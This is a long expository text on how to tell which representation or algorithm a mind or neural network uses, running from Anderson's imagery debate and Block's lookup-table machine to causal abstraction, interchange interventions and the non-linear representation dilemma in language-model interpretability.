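| See a mark at the top right | dot at top right | 1 |
| First quarter turn | dot at bottom right | 2 |
| Second quarter turn | dot at bottom left | 3 |
| Answer | "bottom left" | "bottom left" |

Here f replaces each picture with its number. As defined, T\* is computed by drawing the picture, turning it, and reading off the new number. A shortcut is to add 1, except that 3 goes back to 0. If each addition takes as long as each turn, the two models also match in their response times.

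Anderson applied the same method to the rotated letters. His propositional model describes an R as five straight lines and a half-circle. It also records their lengths, the angles between them, and the direction of each important point from the letter's axis. Turning the letter changes only those directions, so a model that adjusts them in small steps takes longer when the letter is more tilted, just as a model that turns a picture does.

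Anderson's two models pass through matching states in matching order, which is Buller's condition for strong equivalence. By that standard, they carry out one algorithm in two formats. Anderson nearly said so himself when he agreed with people who felt that the difference between two such models was almost meaningless. Evans's two speakers differ in more than format, because one uses a shared state for *Fa* and *Ga* and the other does not. No relabelling of states turns one speaker into the other while keeping the causes the same. The theorem therefore makes it hard to tell a state's format from how people respond, but it gives no reason to think that every question about inner steps is unanswerable.

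### What the critics said

Zenon Pylyshyn, the best-known opponent of the picture theory, also objected to Anderson's argument in 1979. As he later restated the point, two theories may predict the same response times for different reasons. In one, the times might simply come from an equation, while in the other they reflect the number of operations the system performs. He thought any psychologist would still prefer the second theory.

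In the example of the marked square, the number model could add 2 in a single step, and it would add 1 twice only if someone had built it to imitate the picture model. Anderson answered in 1978 that a computer can also turn a picture through any angle in one step, so small, slow turns of a picture need explaining just as much as small, slow changes to a number. This seems right, since calling something a picture doesn't explain why turning it takes time. But if we had independent evidence that the brain stores images in a sheet of cells, each of which can pass its contents only to its neighbours, slow turning would follow from the way the sheet works, and nothing similar would make the number model slow.

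Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, argued that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions at all. He listed several fallacies, including the assumption that an invertible function connects the corresponding states of rival theories. If a picture records exactly how far the lamp is from the table and the description records only that the lamp is above it, many pictures share one description. No f⁻¹ can recover the right picture, and a person using the description could not answer some questions that a person using the picture could. Anderson's proof excludes such cases through a condition he called preservation of internal distinctions. He thought the condition was easy to meet because a detailed enough description can contain everything in a picture. Hayes-Roth's point still applies to the actual theories of the time, which might well keep different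 information.

Anderson also considered the complaint that f T f⁻¹ is a clumsy process. He replied that the formula only proves that some suitable process exists, and that a much simpler one may do the same job, as adding 1 does. Another complaint was that the imagery theory had predicted the results, while the propositional theory had to be adjusted afterwards. Anderson replied that the predictions came from a format combined with a set of processes, so the combination should get the credit. He answered Hayes-Roth and Pylyshyn directly in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979).

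Anderson did not give up on psychology, but recommended building a model that fits the evidence without trying to prove that it is the only one that does. Most models fall far short of fitting all the evidence, and an experiment that refutes a model also refutes every model exactly equivalent to it.

### Times, errors and brains

Response times narrowed the choice a little once researchers combined them with assumptions about efficiency. Cooper had found that people compared complicated shapes as quickly as simple ones, which suggested that they compared all the parts at once. Comparisons of verbal material got slower as the material became more complex. A theory with a single format for both could reproduce this difference only by assuming that people did not use their ability to compare everything at once when the material was verbal. Anderson called that assumption "outrageously inefficient".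 He was less sure about the experiment behind the argument, because making a comparison harder also raised the number of errors.

Efficiency is a risky basis for choosing between theories, as Sternberg's memory experiment suggests. It also conflicted with simplicity, which favored a single format because that would need only one set of psychological laws. The programming language LISP originally had only lists, but programmers added arrays and text strings because lists were a slow way to handle some kinds of information. By analogy, Anderson found it plausible that people have three formats, for spatial, verbal and abstract material. He doubted that either efficiency or simplicity could show what any of the formats was like.

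Theories of mental descriptions and theories of mental pictures can also both explain people's errors. Pylyshyn had pointed out that people who forget part of an image tend to lose a meaningful part of the scene, and seldom something like a torn-off corner, which seems to favor descriptions. Anderson responded with a picture model in which a chess position consists of several small overlapping pictures, linked to each other and to phrases such as "knight attacks king", so that losing one picture would mean losing a meaningful group of pieces.

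Damage to *part* of a representation is harder to imitate. Suppose the picture model's top-right cell stops working. A mark there vanishes, and the other three positions are unaffected. Now suppose the number model stores its numbers as two binary digits, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the second digit sticks at 0. A mark at the top right becomes one at the top left, and a mark at the bottom left becomes one at the bottom right. The function f matches whole states with whole states, so the theorem doesn't imply that a broken cell corresponds to a broken digit. Comparing the errors that damage causes in each model applies Evans's test of loss to images.

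Anderson agreed that evidence from the brain could settle the question of format, but he didn't think anyone had such evidence. Studies of patients and healthy people suggested that the left half of the brain was better at verbal tasks and the right half at spatial ones. That is compatible with a single format if the two halves store propositions about different things or run different procedures on the same propositions. In a 1975 experiment by Karalyn Patterson and John Bradshaw, people learned a set of faces and then compared them with test faces. The right half did better when the comparison was easy, and the left half did better when it was hard. Since people had learned the faces in the same way for both tasks, the difference seemed to come from how they compared the faces, not from what they had stored.

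From the 1990s, researchers could scan people's brains while they imagined things. Many scanning studies, though not all, found activity in visual areas laid out roughly like a map of what the eyes see. That makes a spatial format more plausible than it was in 1978. But the activity might be a by-product of imagining, and ruling this out requires showing that later steps depend on the layout. In *Mental imagery*, Pylyshyn (2002) was still arguing against the picture view, which he described as very nearly universal among imagery researchers.

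### A table too large to use

Some mechanisms can be ruled out without examining anyone's brain, because they would be too big or too slow. The standard example is a machine with a stored reply to everything, which Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which one side's remarks are sensible. When the questioner types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the questioner types C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B, C and types its fourth sentence, and so on.

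Block used the machine to argue that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour. He compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he is good at chess.

The list would be enormous. Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour-long conversation has 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. The list's size doesn't undermine Block's argument, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence and needs only a machine that is logically possible.

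If we want to know how actual people work, though, the number is a good reason to dismiss the list. The same reasoning applies to grammar. A speaker could know Evans's tiny language through one axiom for each sentence, and we need evidence about learning and loss to tell whether they do. No one could know English that way, because hearing 10¹⁵ sentences once each, at one every ten seconds, would take over 300 million years.

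Anderson's theorem also depends on speed. A system that translated a number into a picture, rotated the picture and translated it back would have to do three steps in the time the picture model takes to do one. Anderson had to assume that it could work fast enough, and he accepted that knowledge of the brain might show otherwise. A limit on the brain's speed could rule out the three-step system without ruling out one that takes the shortcut of adding 1.

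These exclusions rely on more than behaviour. Block considers a critic who would call a system intelligent only if it avoids an explosive growth in searching. He replies that this is already a condition on the system's internal processing. Similarly, we can rule out the list by its size only because we know something about how much a brain can hold and how long a person lives.

Such limits would still leave more than one possible mechanism. Block mentions several ways to shrink his machine. It could store conversations as a branching tree, so that conversations with the same opening share a single copy of it, or use only the 850 words of Basic English. It could also combine a smaller set of stored replies with tricks like those Joseph Weizenbaum's program used in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist, such as picking out the word "father" and asking about it. Since most people would get bored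 and distracted in a long test, the machine could match them without being perfect.

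## A network that judges sameness: testing an algorithm by intervention

Researchers can change one of a neural network's inner states to see which outputs it affects, something Davies could only imagine doing with a speaker and their sentences. They have worked out the method on a puzzle about sameness called the *hierarchical equality task*, in which someone sees two pairs of objects. The right answer is yes if both pairs match (AA and BB) or neither does (AB and CD), and no if only one does (AA and BC). An obvious algorithm is to compare the objects within each pair and then compare the two results, but a network could give all the right answers without working this way.

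### A test of abstract thought

William James called the sense of sameness "the very keel and backbone of our thinking". The pairs AA and BB have no object in common, so seeing that they are alike requires comparing the relation within each pair. Psychologists regard this kind of comparison as a basis of analogy. In 1983 the psychologist David Premack suggested that the ability might depend on language.

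Later work with animals has weakened that idea. *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks* (Truppa, Piano Mortari and colleagues, 2011) describes a version in which an animal sees one display and picks another that shows the same relation. Gorillas and orangutans have succeeded at it without training in symbols, and so have baboons and pigeons when each display held 16 pictures instead of two.

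Their own experiment with five capuchin monkeys shows that success is easy to misread. Three of the monkeys learned to choose correctly among four displays at least 80% of the time, after an average of 11,639 trials. None of the three reached that level immediately when the pictures changed, so they may have learned what to do with particular displays without judging sameness. Under other training conditions, however, Truppa and colleagues found evidence that capuchins can match new displays.

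Some psychologists have used the argument from success here too, claiming that anyone who solves such tasks must have something like a symbol for "same". In *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) object that bees and newborn babies detect sameness in simpler tasks. The argument would therefore imply that almost every animal has symbols, and it couldn't explain why some sameness tasks are so much harder than others.

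### Why networks seemed unable to learn it

Around 2000, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that standard networks can't learn even simple sameness in a way that extends to new objects. He was right about the networks he tested, but they failed because of how he coded the inputs. Suppose each object has its own input unit, which is 1 when the object is present and 0 otherwise. Training changes a weight only when the unit that feeds it is active. If an object never appears in training, its unit is always 0, so its weights keep their random starting values and the network's answers about that object are unpredictable.

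Geiger and colleagues instead gave each object a random list of numbers, so that every object used all the input units. They tested the networks only on objects that had not appeared in training. A network with one hidden layer learned to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones almost perfectly, though it needed more than 1,000 examples. The hierarchical task took more than 20,000 examples with two hidden layers and nearly 100,000 with one.

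They also trained a network on single pairs and then used it three times, once on each pair and once on the two results. It did better than chance on the hierarchical task before training on any examples of it, and was almost perfect within 2,000 examples. But the researchers had arranged the three comparisons by hand. They had not done that for the ordinary network, and its accuracy on new objects did not show whether it made the comparisons at all. Even for single pairs, they acknowledged that a network might have learned only "how to simulate that relation".

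### Causal abstraction

Atticus Geiger and various co-authors have since developed a way to find out. They use *causal abstraction*, a relation between a detailed model and a simple one in which matching interventions have matching effects. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a general theory of it. Testing a network against an algorithm takes four steps.

1. Describe both as *causal models*. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that gives its value from the values of others. The algorithm has seven variables: the four objects, the comparisons B₁ and B₂, and the answer C. In the network, every unit is a variable.
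2. Define interventions. An intervention overrides a variable's rule and fixes its value, while all the other rules stay in force. If we fix B₁ at "different", C still comes from comparing B₁ with B₂.
3. Choose an alignment map. Each variable of the algorithm gets its own group of units, and the map says which activations of the group stand for which value. Some units may belong to no group.
4. Compare two routes. On one, we intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the outcome into the algorithm's terms. On the other, we translate the intervention first and carry it out on the algorithm. Both must lead to the same result.

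In symbols, the requirement is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The map ω translates the intervention into one on the algorithm, and τ translates the resulting values into the algorithm's values. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the equation holds for every intervention that has a translation. Cummins's condition for performing a task has the same form, except that we may change only the input. Chalmers's requirement that a system's parts follow the program's rules in all circumstances, which the rock failed, is close to the requirement for causal abstraction.

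### A network built by hand

A small network from Geiger and colleagues' paper on computational explanation meets the requirement. It has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, which we can take to be 0 or 1. Let r be the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The first hidden layer is

h₁ = r(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = r(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = r(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = r(x₄ − x₃).

If x₁ and x₂ are equal, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If they differ, one of the two is 1. The units h₃ and h₄ do the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer is

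k₁ = r(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = r(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), k₃ = h₁ + h₂, k₄ = h₃ + h₄,

and the output is

y = r(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄).

We read an output of 0 as "yes" and a positive output as "no".

| First pair, second pair | k₁ + k₂ | k₃ + k₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same, same | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| same, different | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | no |
| different, same | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | no |
| different, different | 0 | 2 | 0 (from −1.98) | yes |

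The alignment map assigns h₁ and h₂ to B₁, h₃ and h₄ to B₂, and the output y to C. The second hidden layer belongs to no group. Each comparison (B₁ or B₂) has the value "same" when its two units are equal.

To test the map, we can use an *interchange intervention*. We run the network on one input, the *base*, but replace some of its activations (here, h₁ and h₂) with those from a run on another input, the *source*.

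| Run | Input | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 1, 0 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| Source | 1 0, 0 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Base, with h₁ and h₂ from the source | 1 1, 0 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | yes |

The algorithm gives the same result. On the base input, B₁ is "same" and B₂ is "different". If we replace B₁ with its value on the source input, both variables are "different", so the answer is yes. Neither original input gives a yes, so the new answer can't be a copy of either original one.

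A worse map, such as one that assigns only h₁ to B₁, would fail the test. If the base is 0 1, 0 0 and the source is 1 1, 0 0, the algorithm with B₁ from the source outputs yes, because both pairs are now "same". But h₁ is 0 in both runs, so copying it changes nothing and the network still outputs no.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of such interventions after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. With the right map, the hand-built network scores 100%, because after any swap h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄ are each still 0 or 1, and the output depends only on whether they are equal.

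### Turning the axes

Trained networks seldom keep their variables in separate units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that computes AND. Its inputs are 0 or 1, and its two hidden units are approximately

p = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and q = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

The network outputs "true" if p + q is above 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The proposed algorithm stores the two inputs separately and then combines them.

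Let the base be (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). If we replace the algorithm's first stored value with the one from the source, it has two 1s and outputs "true". In the network, we might try replacing p in the same way. The base has p = −0.34 and q = 0.94, while the source has p = 0.60. After the swap, p + q is only 1.54, so the network outputs "false", and the algorithm seems to be the wrong description of the network.

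However, p and q are x₁ and x₂ measured along axes turned by 20 degrees. If we turn the axes back, the base is the point (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). We replace the base's first coordinate with the source's, which gives (1, 1), and turn the axes by 20 degrees again. Now p is 0.60, q is 1.28 and their sum is 1.88, so the network answers "true", as the algorithm does. The network therefore contains both of the algorithm's variables, with each one spread over both units.

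In a larger layer, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so *distributed alignment search* finds one by training. It takes a base and one or more sources, rotates their activations, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation to bring the network's answer closer to the one the algorithm gives after the matching swap. The network's weights stay fixed.

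### The trained network

Geiger and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on 1.92 million examples of the hierarchical equality task, and it classified every test example correctly. They then compared the network with three algorithms that also solve the task perfectly. One stores both comparisons, another stores only the first comparison and leaves the rest to the last step, and the third stores only the identity of the first object. The table gives the best IIA for each algorithm in the first hidden layer. Guessing would score about 50%, since the task has two equally common answers.

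| What the algorithm stores | Best match without rotation | Best match with rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | 73% | 100% |
| First comparison only | 64% | 99% |
| First object's identity | 50% | 52% |

With rotation, the algorithm that stores both comparisons matched the network perfectly, using eight rotated coordinates for each comparison in a layer of 16 units. With one coordinate for each, it scored 88%. The best score fell to 67% in the second hidden layer and 53% in the third, presumably because the network had by then combined the comparisons into an answer.

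The evidence is weaker for the claim that no match exists without rotation. Trying every group of 16 units out of 32 would have taken an estimated 600 million seconds (about 19 years), while learning a rotation took 502 seconds. The researchers therefore tried only groups of neighbouring units, plus the unrotated map closest to the rotation they had learned. Because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary, the neighbouring groups were an arbitrary sample. The scores with rotation may also be somewhat inflated, because they are the best of three runs and come from the interventions used to train the rotation.

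### What the swaps add to success

Ordinary accuracy is the special case of IIA in which the base and source are the same input, so the swap changes nothing. The binary version of the task has only 16 inputs, but each comparison we might swap can be tested on 256 combinations of base and source, and algorithms that give the same output on all 16 inputs can give different outputs after a swap.

We would expect the trained network's perfect test score whether it stored two comparisons or only the first object's identity. The swaps supported the first hypothesis, while the second scored at about chance. The BLiMP questions about verbs next to their subjects couldn't provide this kind of evidence.

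Swaps don't identify a single algorithm, though. The algorithm that stores only the first comparison scored 99%, and it is compatible with the one that stores both, since it only leaves out a variable. IIA also measures only the final answer, so an algorithm with a step that doesn't affect its answer could score 100% if we assigned that step to units that have no effect.

A perfect score can also be misleading if the swapped units store the two objects of the first pair but not the result of comparing them. Replacing both objects also replaces the relation between them, so the swap looks just like a swap of "same" for "different". Geiger and colleagues checked for this by searching for the first object's identity within the coordinates that matched the first comparison. They reached an IIA of only about 51%, which suggests that the network had made the comparison by that point.

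The same check gave a different result for BERT, a language model. The researchers had trained it further to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies that he is talking to someone in a car, but "The people are not playing sitars" doesn't imply that they are not playing instruments. The proposed algorithm works out whether the first word implies the second, and reverses the result if the sentences contain "not". It matched BERT with an IIA of 100%. But part of the coordinates that seemed to hold the relation between the words matched the identity of one word, with an IIA of up to 98%. The researchers concluded that BERT was storing the two words there rather than the relation between them.

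### When an inner state represents something

The network's rotated coordinates may *represent* the sameness of a pair. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposed the three criteria discussed in connection with Putnam's rock, for networks that process language. Here they require that the coordinates carry information about whether the two objects match, that the network use this information, and that the coordinates can misrepresent whether the objects match.

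The network's inputs already contain all the information needed to tell whether a pair matches, even though nothing has compared the objects yet. *Use and usability* (2026) adds that information gives no basis for speaking of error. Someone wearing prism glasses may reach to the left for an object on the right. The visual signals in that person's brain still carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's, so a lack of information can't explain the error.

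Interchange interventions provide evidence that the network uses the state, since changing the state changes the answer in the way the algorithm requires. They also show what an error in the state would do. If we give the network a matching pair but set its coordinates to "different", it answers as if the pair were different.

Errors that arise without outside interference are harder to classify. Imagine a network that treats one particular pair, XY, as a match. We could say that it follows the usual algorithm and misrepresents XY, or that it perfectly follows a slightly different algorithm, whose first step checks whether the objects are the same *or* are X and Y. On the second description, the network misrepresents nothing. Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation seems to require a reason to prefer the less exact description, such as its simplicity or its success in predicting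 new cases.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects misrepresentation as a criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. It also objects to tying the definition to one task, because we then can't say that a network represents something in general. Dropping the criterion would avoid the puzzle about XY, but we would still need to decide which algorithm best describes the network.

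### Which maps to allow

Rotation relaxes Chalmers's rule that each part of a program needs its own physical region, since two variables can now share all their units. Geiger and colleagues generalize this in a definition they call *abstraction under translation*. We translate the network into new variables with a reversible map, then group those variables as before. The network implements an algorithm if some permitted translation makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the result, so whether it does depends on which translations we permit.

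They give an example of a translation that seems to go too far. A circuit has two middle units, D₁ and D₂. D₁ compares the first pair, while D₂ computes the answer directly from all four inputs. The output copies D₂, and nothing uses D₁. This doesn't look like the algorithm with two comparisons, but we can relabel the circuit. We count "same" and "yes" as 1, and "different" and "no" as 0. Let B₁ be D₁, and let B₂ be "same" if D₁ and D₂ are equal and "different" otherwise.

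| D₁ | D₂ | B₁ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| same | yes | same | same |
| same | no | same | different |
| different | yes | different | different |
| different | no | different | same |

B₂ now always has the right value for the second pair, and we can recover D₁ and D₂ from B₁ and B₂. Under this translation, the circuit implements the algorithm after all. But the interventions have become strange, because to set B₁ to "same" we have to fix D₁ and also rewire D₂ so that it compares only the third and fourth inputs. As in Cummins's multiplication trick, whoever applies the map does much of the computation.

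Allowing only rotations rules out this relabelling, because whether two units agree is not a weighted sum of their values. Another reason to favour rotations and other linear maps is that each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer, so it can easily use information that lies along a straight direction.

Still, a network might not store everything that way. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored a symbol's identity as a direction and its place in the sequence as a size. A search limited to rotations could miss this scheme.

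Even a search limited to rotations can find a false match. Geiger and colleagues ran their search on networks with random weights, which got only half the answers right. In small networks, no rotation raised the IIA above chance. When the hidden layer was far larger than the 16 numbers in the input, the search did raise it, because there was more random structure to choose from. More flexible maps widen that choice further, and with no limits on the map, almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm.

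## Untrained language models that match an algorithm they cannot perform

A rotation is a restricted kind of alignment map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any reversible map is allowed, a network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task. They also found maps that matched an algorithm to language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

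### What the theorem assumes

A map is reversible if it never gives two hidden states the same translation, so that we can always translate back. The test works as it did with rotations. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. We could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and of digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer.
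3. In every layer, each possible answer has at least one hidden state that would make the network give that answer.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to provide one for each of the algorithm's variables and a spare one in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, for any algorithm that solves the task, there is a reversible map that makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network, as tested by interchange interventions. The theorem covers only swaps that use values the network itself produces, which are the ones researchers normally test.

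The second assumption can hold even though a unit that replaces negative numbers with zero throws information away. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, satisfies it with probability 1 when its weights are random, if we ignore rounding. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same hidden state. The third assumption can fail for models with very large vocabularies, although earlier work suggests that it seldom does.

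### How to build a map that always works

The proof gives a procedure that we can follow on the binary version of the hierarchical equality task, which has only 16 inputs. We number each input by reading its four digits as a binary number, so (1 1, 0 1) is number 13 and (1 0, 0 0) is number 8. Suppose the network has a hidden layer with three units.

1. Give each input's hidden state a code that repeats the input's number in every coordinate. Input 13 gets (13, 13, 13) and input 8 gets (8, 8, 8).
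2. Assign the first coordinate to B₁, the comparison of the first pair, and the second coordinate to B₂. A table gives their values. For example, a 13 in the first coordinate means "same", because the first pair of input 13 is 1 1.
3. Swap the first coordinate of input 13 for that of input 8, which gives (8, 13, 13). No input has this code, so we can decide which hidden state it stands for. B₁ is now "different" and so is B₂, so the algorithm's answer is yes. We pick an unused hidden state that makes the network answer yes.
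4. Do the same for every other combination. There are 16³ = 4,096 codes, and only 16 of them belong to real inputs, so we choose hidden states for the other 4,080.

The network now agrees with the algorithm after every swap, because we chose the hidden states to make it agree. We can't run out of hidden states, since a small enough change to one leaves the answer the same, so infinitely many hidden states give each answer. This works even if the list of inputs is endless, because there are far more real numbers to use as codes than there are inputs.

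We don't have this freedom when there is no swap, because the code (13, 13, 13) must translate back into the hidden state it came from. The network then gives its normal answer, so the theorem requires a network that solves the task.

Putnam reached a similar conclusion about systems with inputs and outputs, but his map did not predict what would happen if one part changed. This map predicts this correctly. It also avoids Chalmers's requirement that each variable have its own physical region, because every coordinate can depend on every unit. A rotation also mixes units, but it can't send each new code to a hidden state of our choice, so the recipe doesn't work with rotations.

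The theorem establishes only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues call the construction "a form of extreme overfitting" because it uses complete information about the network and the inputs. The proof gives no reason to think that training could find such a map, or that the map would work on inputs not used to construct it.

### Matching a network that guesses

Sutter and colleagues returned to the hierarchical equality task to see what training could find, using a network with three hidden layers of 16 units each. They compared three kinds of map. The first kept the original units, the second was a linear map equivalent to a rotation, and the third was a *reversible residual network*, a neural network whose steps can be undone exactly. This third map had up to ten layers and was trained on 1.28 million swaps.

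With the linear map, the algorithm that stores both comparisons matched the early layers well and the third layer poorly, as Geiger and colleagues had found. The poor match had suggested that the network had already combined the comparisons by the third layer. With the non-linear map, the algorithm matched every layer nearly perfectly, which removed that evidence.

The researchers then tried the same network before training, when its answers were no better than chance. Their most complex map still reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer, where chance is about 50%. The theorem doesn't predict this, because the untrained network doesn't solve the task.

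The algorithm that stores the identity of the first object never matched, even in the trained network. It scored about 50% with all three maps, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. The non-linear map fitted over 99% of swaps when Sutter and colleagues trained it on just 1,000, but no more than 55% when they used the full 1.28 million. They concluded that the map was probably too small. Inputs with the same comparison results had very similar hidden states, the closest being about 0.0006 apart in the first layer, while inputs with different results were never closer than about 0.011. A map would therefore have to magnify tiny differences to recover the first object. This failure may be evidence about the network, which separated inputs by comparison result much more than by object.

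In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues chose the algorithm each network would use. The task has three pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the first two pairs both match or the last two pairs both match. One algorithm checks each of those conditions and combines the results with OR. Another checks whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one of the outer pairs matches, then combines the results with AND. The researchers trained one network for each algorithm to store that algorithm's intermediate values in its second layer.

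| Algorithm built into the network | That algorithm, linear map | The other algorithm, linear map | The other algorithm, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ANDs, then OR | about 100% | about 75% | nearly 100% |
| One OR, then AND | about 100% | about 65% | 100% |

The linear map identified the right algorithm for each network. The non-linear map matched both algorithms to both networks, so its scores could not show a difference the researchers had deliberately built in.

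### Juana, Kristi and the mango

The same thing happened with language models. Sutter and colleagues used four sizes of Pythia, from 31 million to 410 million weights. Pythia is a family of models released with snapshots from throughout their training. The task was *indirect object identification*. For example, a text introduces two friends, Juana and Kristi, who find a mango, and continues "Kristi gave it to". The correct next word is "Juana".

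The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. If the giver is the first person mentioned, the order is ABAB and the answer is the second name. If the giver is the second person mentioned, the order is ABBA and the answer is the first name. A swap replaces the order in one text with the order in another. For the text about the mango, changing ABBA to ABAB should change the answer from "Juana" to "Kristi".

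Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned the task. But with a non-linear map, the algorithm perfectly matched all four models before training. After full training, it only partly matched the two smaller models, with 31 million and 70 million weights. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the small models' hidden states become so alike late in training that the map can't easily extract the information required for a match.

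Snapshots of the largest model during training show that the result depends on the map. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A map with eight layers gave a nearly perfect match at every snapshot, including the first, when the model's weights were still random. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect match only later in training. The linear map's score roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end.

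Five other training runs of the same model mostly gave the same results. In one run, the model never learned the task. In another, it learned the task, but the search found no good match even with a non-linear map, perhaps because the researchers hadn't tuned the search for it. A low score can therefore result from either a poor search or a wrong algorithm.

All these tests used texts that the map had not seen in training, but the names in them had appeared in the training texts. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the untrained 410-million-parameter model no longer matched the algorithm. The trained model still matched perfectly with a non-linear map and fairly well with a linear one. It seems that the map for the untrained model had learned to handle particular names, whereas the trained model could handle new names itself.

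### Where the computation happens

A flexible map can perform a computation that the network itself does not. The relabelled circuit with the middle units D₁ and D₂, which Geiger and colleagues call M\*, is a simple example. It never compares the second pair separately, but the map creates that comparison by setting B₂ to "same" whenever D₁ (the first comparison) and D₂ (the final answer) agree.

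Suppose the base has a matching first pair and a non-matching second pair, and the source has a non-matching first pair. We swap B₁.

| Step | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit's state on the base | D₁: same | D₂: no |
| Translate | B₁: same | B₂: different |
| Take B₁ from the source | B₁: different | B₂: different |
| Translate back | D₁: different | D₂: yes |

The output copies D₂, so the circuit outputs "yes". The algorithm does too, because both pairs now differ. M\* agrees with the algorithm after every such swap and would score 100%. But the "yes" first appears when we use the map to translate back, and the circuit then only copies it, so the map made the last comparison. The map also computed the second pair's relation, by comparing the circuit's final answer with D₁.

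The map must do even more of the computation when the language model is untrained. The model's hidden states still differ from text to text, so they contain the information needed to recover the names and their order. A large enough map can learn to extract the order, and its inverse can learn which hidden states make the remaining random layers produce a given name. The researchers trained the map on a million swaps, each with the algorithm's answer, which is much like training a network to do the task. The language model mainly supplies a scrambled copy of the text and a way to output a name. With the untrained 31-million-parameter model, the map's error stayed level for about 2,000 training steps and then suddenly fell, as if the map had just learned to solve the task.

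Comparing IIA with ordinary accuracy can show when the map is doing part of the task. When the base and the source are the same text, no map can correct the model's usual answer. If an untrained model fails on ordinary texts but gives the right answer after almost every swap, the map must be contributing to those answers. Sutter and colleagues found that even linear maps sometimes gave an IIA higher than the model's own accuracy, and took this as a sign that those maps too may learn part of the task.

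### The non-linear representation dilemma

These results leave researchers with what Sutter and colleagues call the *non-linear representation dilemma*. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that a network stores in some other way, but if we allow any map, we learn almost nothing from a perfect score.

The simplest policy is to use only linear maps anyway. In the experiments, linear maps identified the built-in algorithms, and they tracked the largest Pythia model's progress better than the non-linear maps did. Sutter and colleagues say this pattern inclines them towards the view that networks store information linearly, but that they can't turn the intuition into an argument. Using a linear map already assumes this view, which they would like to test.

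Evidence from other networks is mixed. Csordás and colleagues showed that small networks trained to repeat sequences use a non-linear scheme. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a large pretrained language model stored an intermediate variable non-linearly, though some variables take up several dimensions. They also mention a model trained on games of Othello, which researchers first reported to store the state of the board non-linearly. Those researchers had tested whether each disc was black or white. Others then found a linear representation by testing whether each disc belonged to the player about to move. So a search with linear maps can fail because researchers are looking for the wrong variable.

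Another option is to allow non-linear maps but penalise complex ones. This would favour the trained Pythia model, which eventually matched the algorithm with a one-layer map, over the untrained model, which needed a much deeper one. But someone would have to decide how large the penalty should be. If one algorithm scores 90% with a rotation and another scores 100% with an eight-layer map, the theory of causal abstraction doesn't determine which describes the network better.

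Researchers had a similar argument about *probes*, classifiers trained to predict a property such as a word's part of speech from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn the property on its own, so its success may be weak evidence about the network. Some researchers proposed measuring how much a probe could memorise. Others wanted to plot its accuracy against its complexity, or to count the bits needed to describe the probe and its errors. According to Sutter and colleagues, researchers never resolved the argument.

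### Testing on new inputs

We could test whether the match holds on inputs unlike those used to find it, instead of limiting the map. Even with a powerful map, testing on new names separated the trained model from the untrained one, which the linear restriction was meant to do.

Testing on new inputs isn't always enough, though. In the hierarchical equality experiments, the test objects were random lists of numbers that weren't in the map's training data, and the untrained network still scored over 80%. Sameness is simple enough for a map to learn in a general form. A map trained on enough names might also learn to handle new ones. The test is most useful when the new inputs differ in a way that the map's training data didn't cover.

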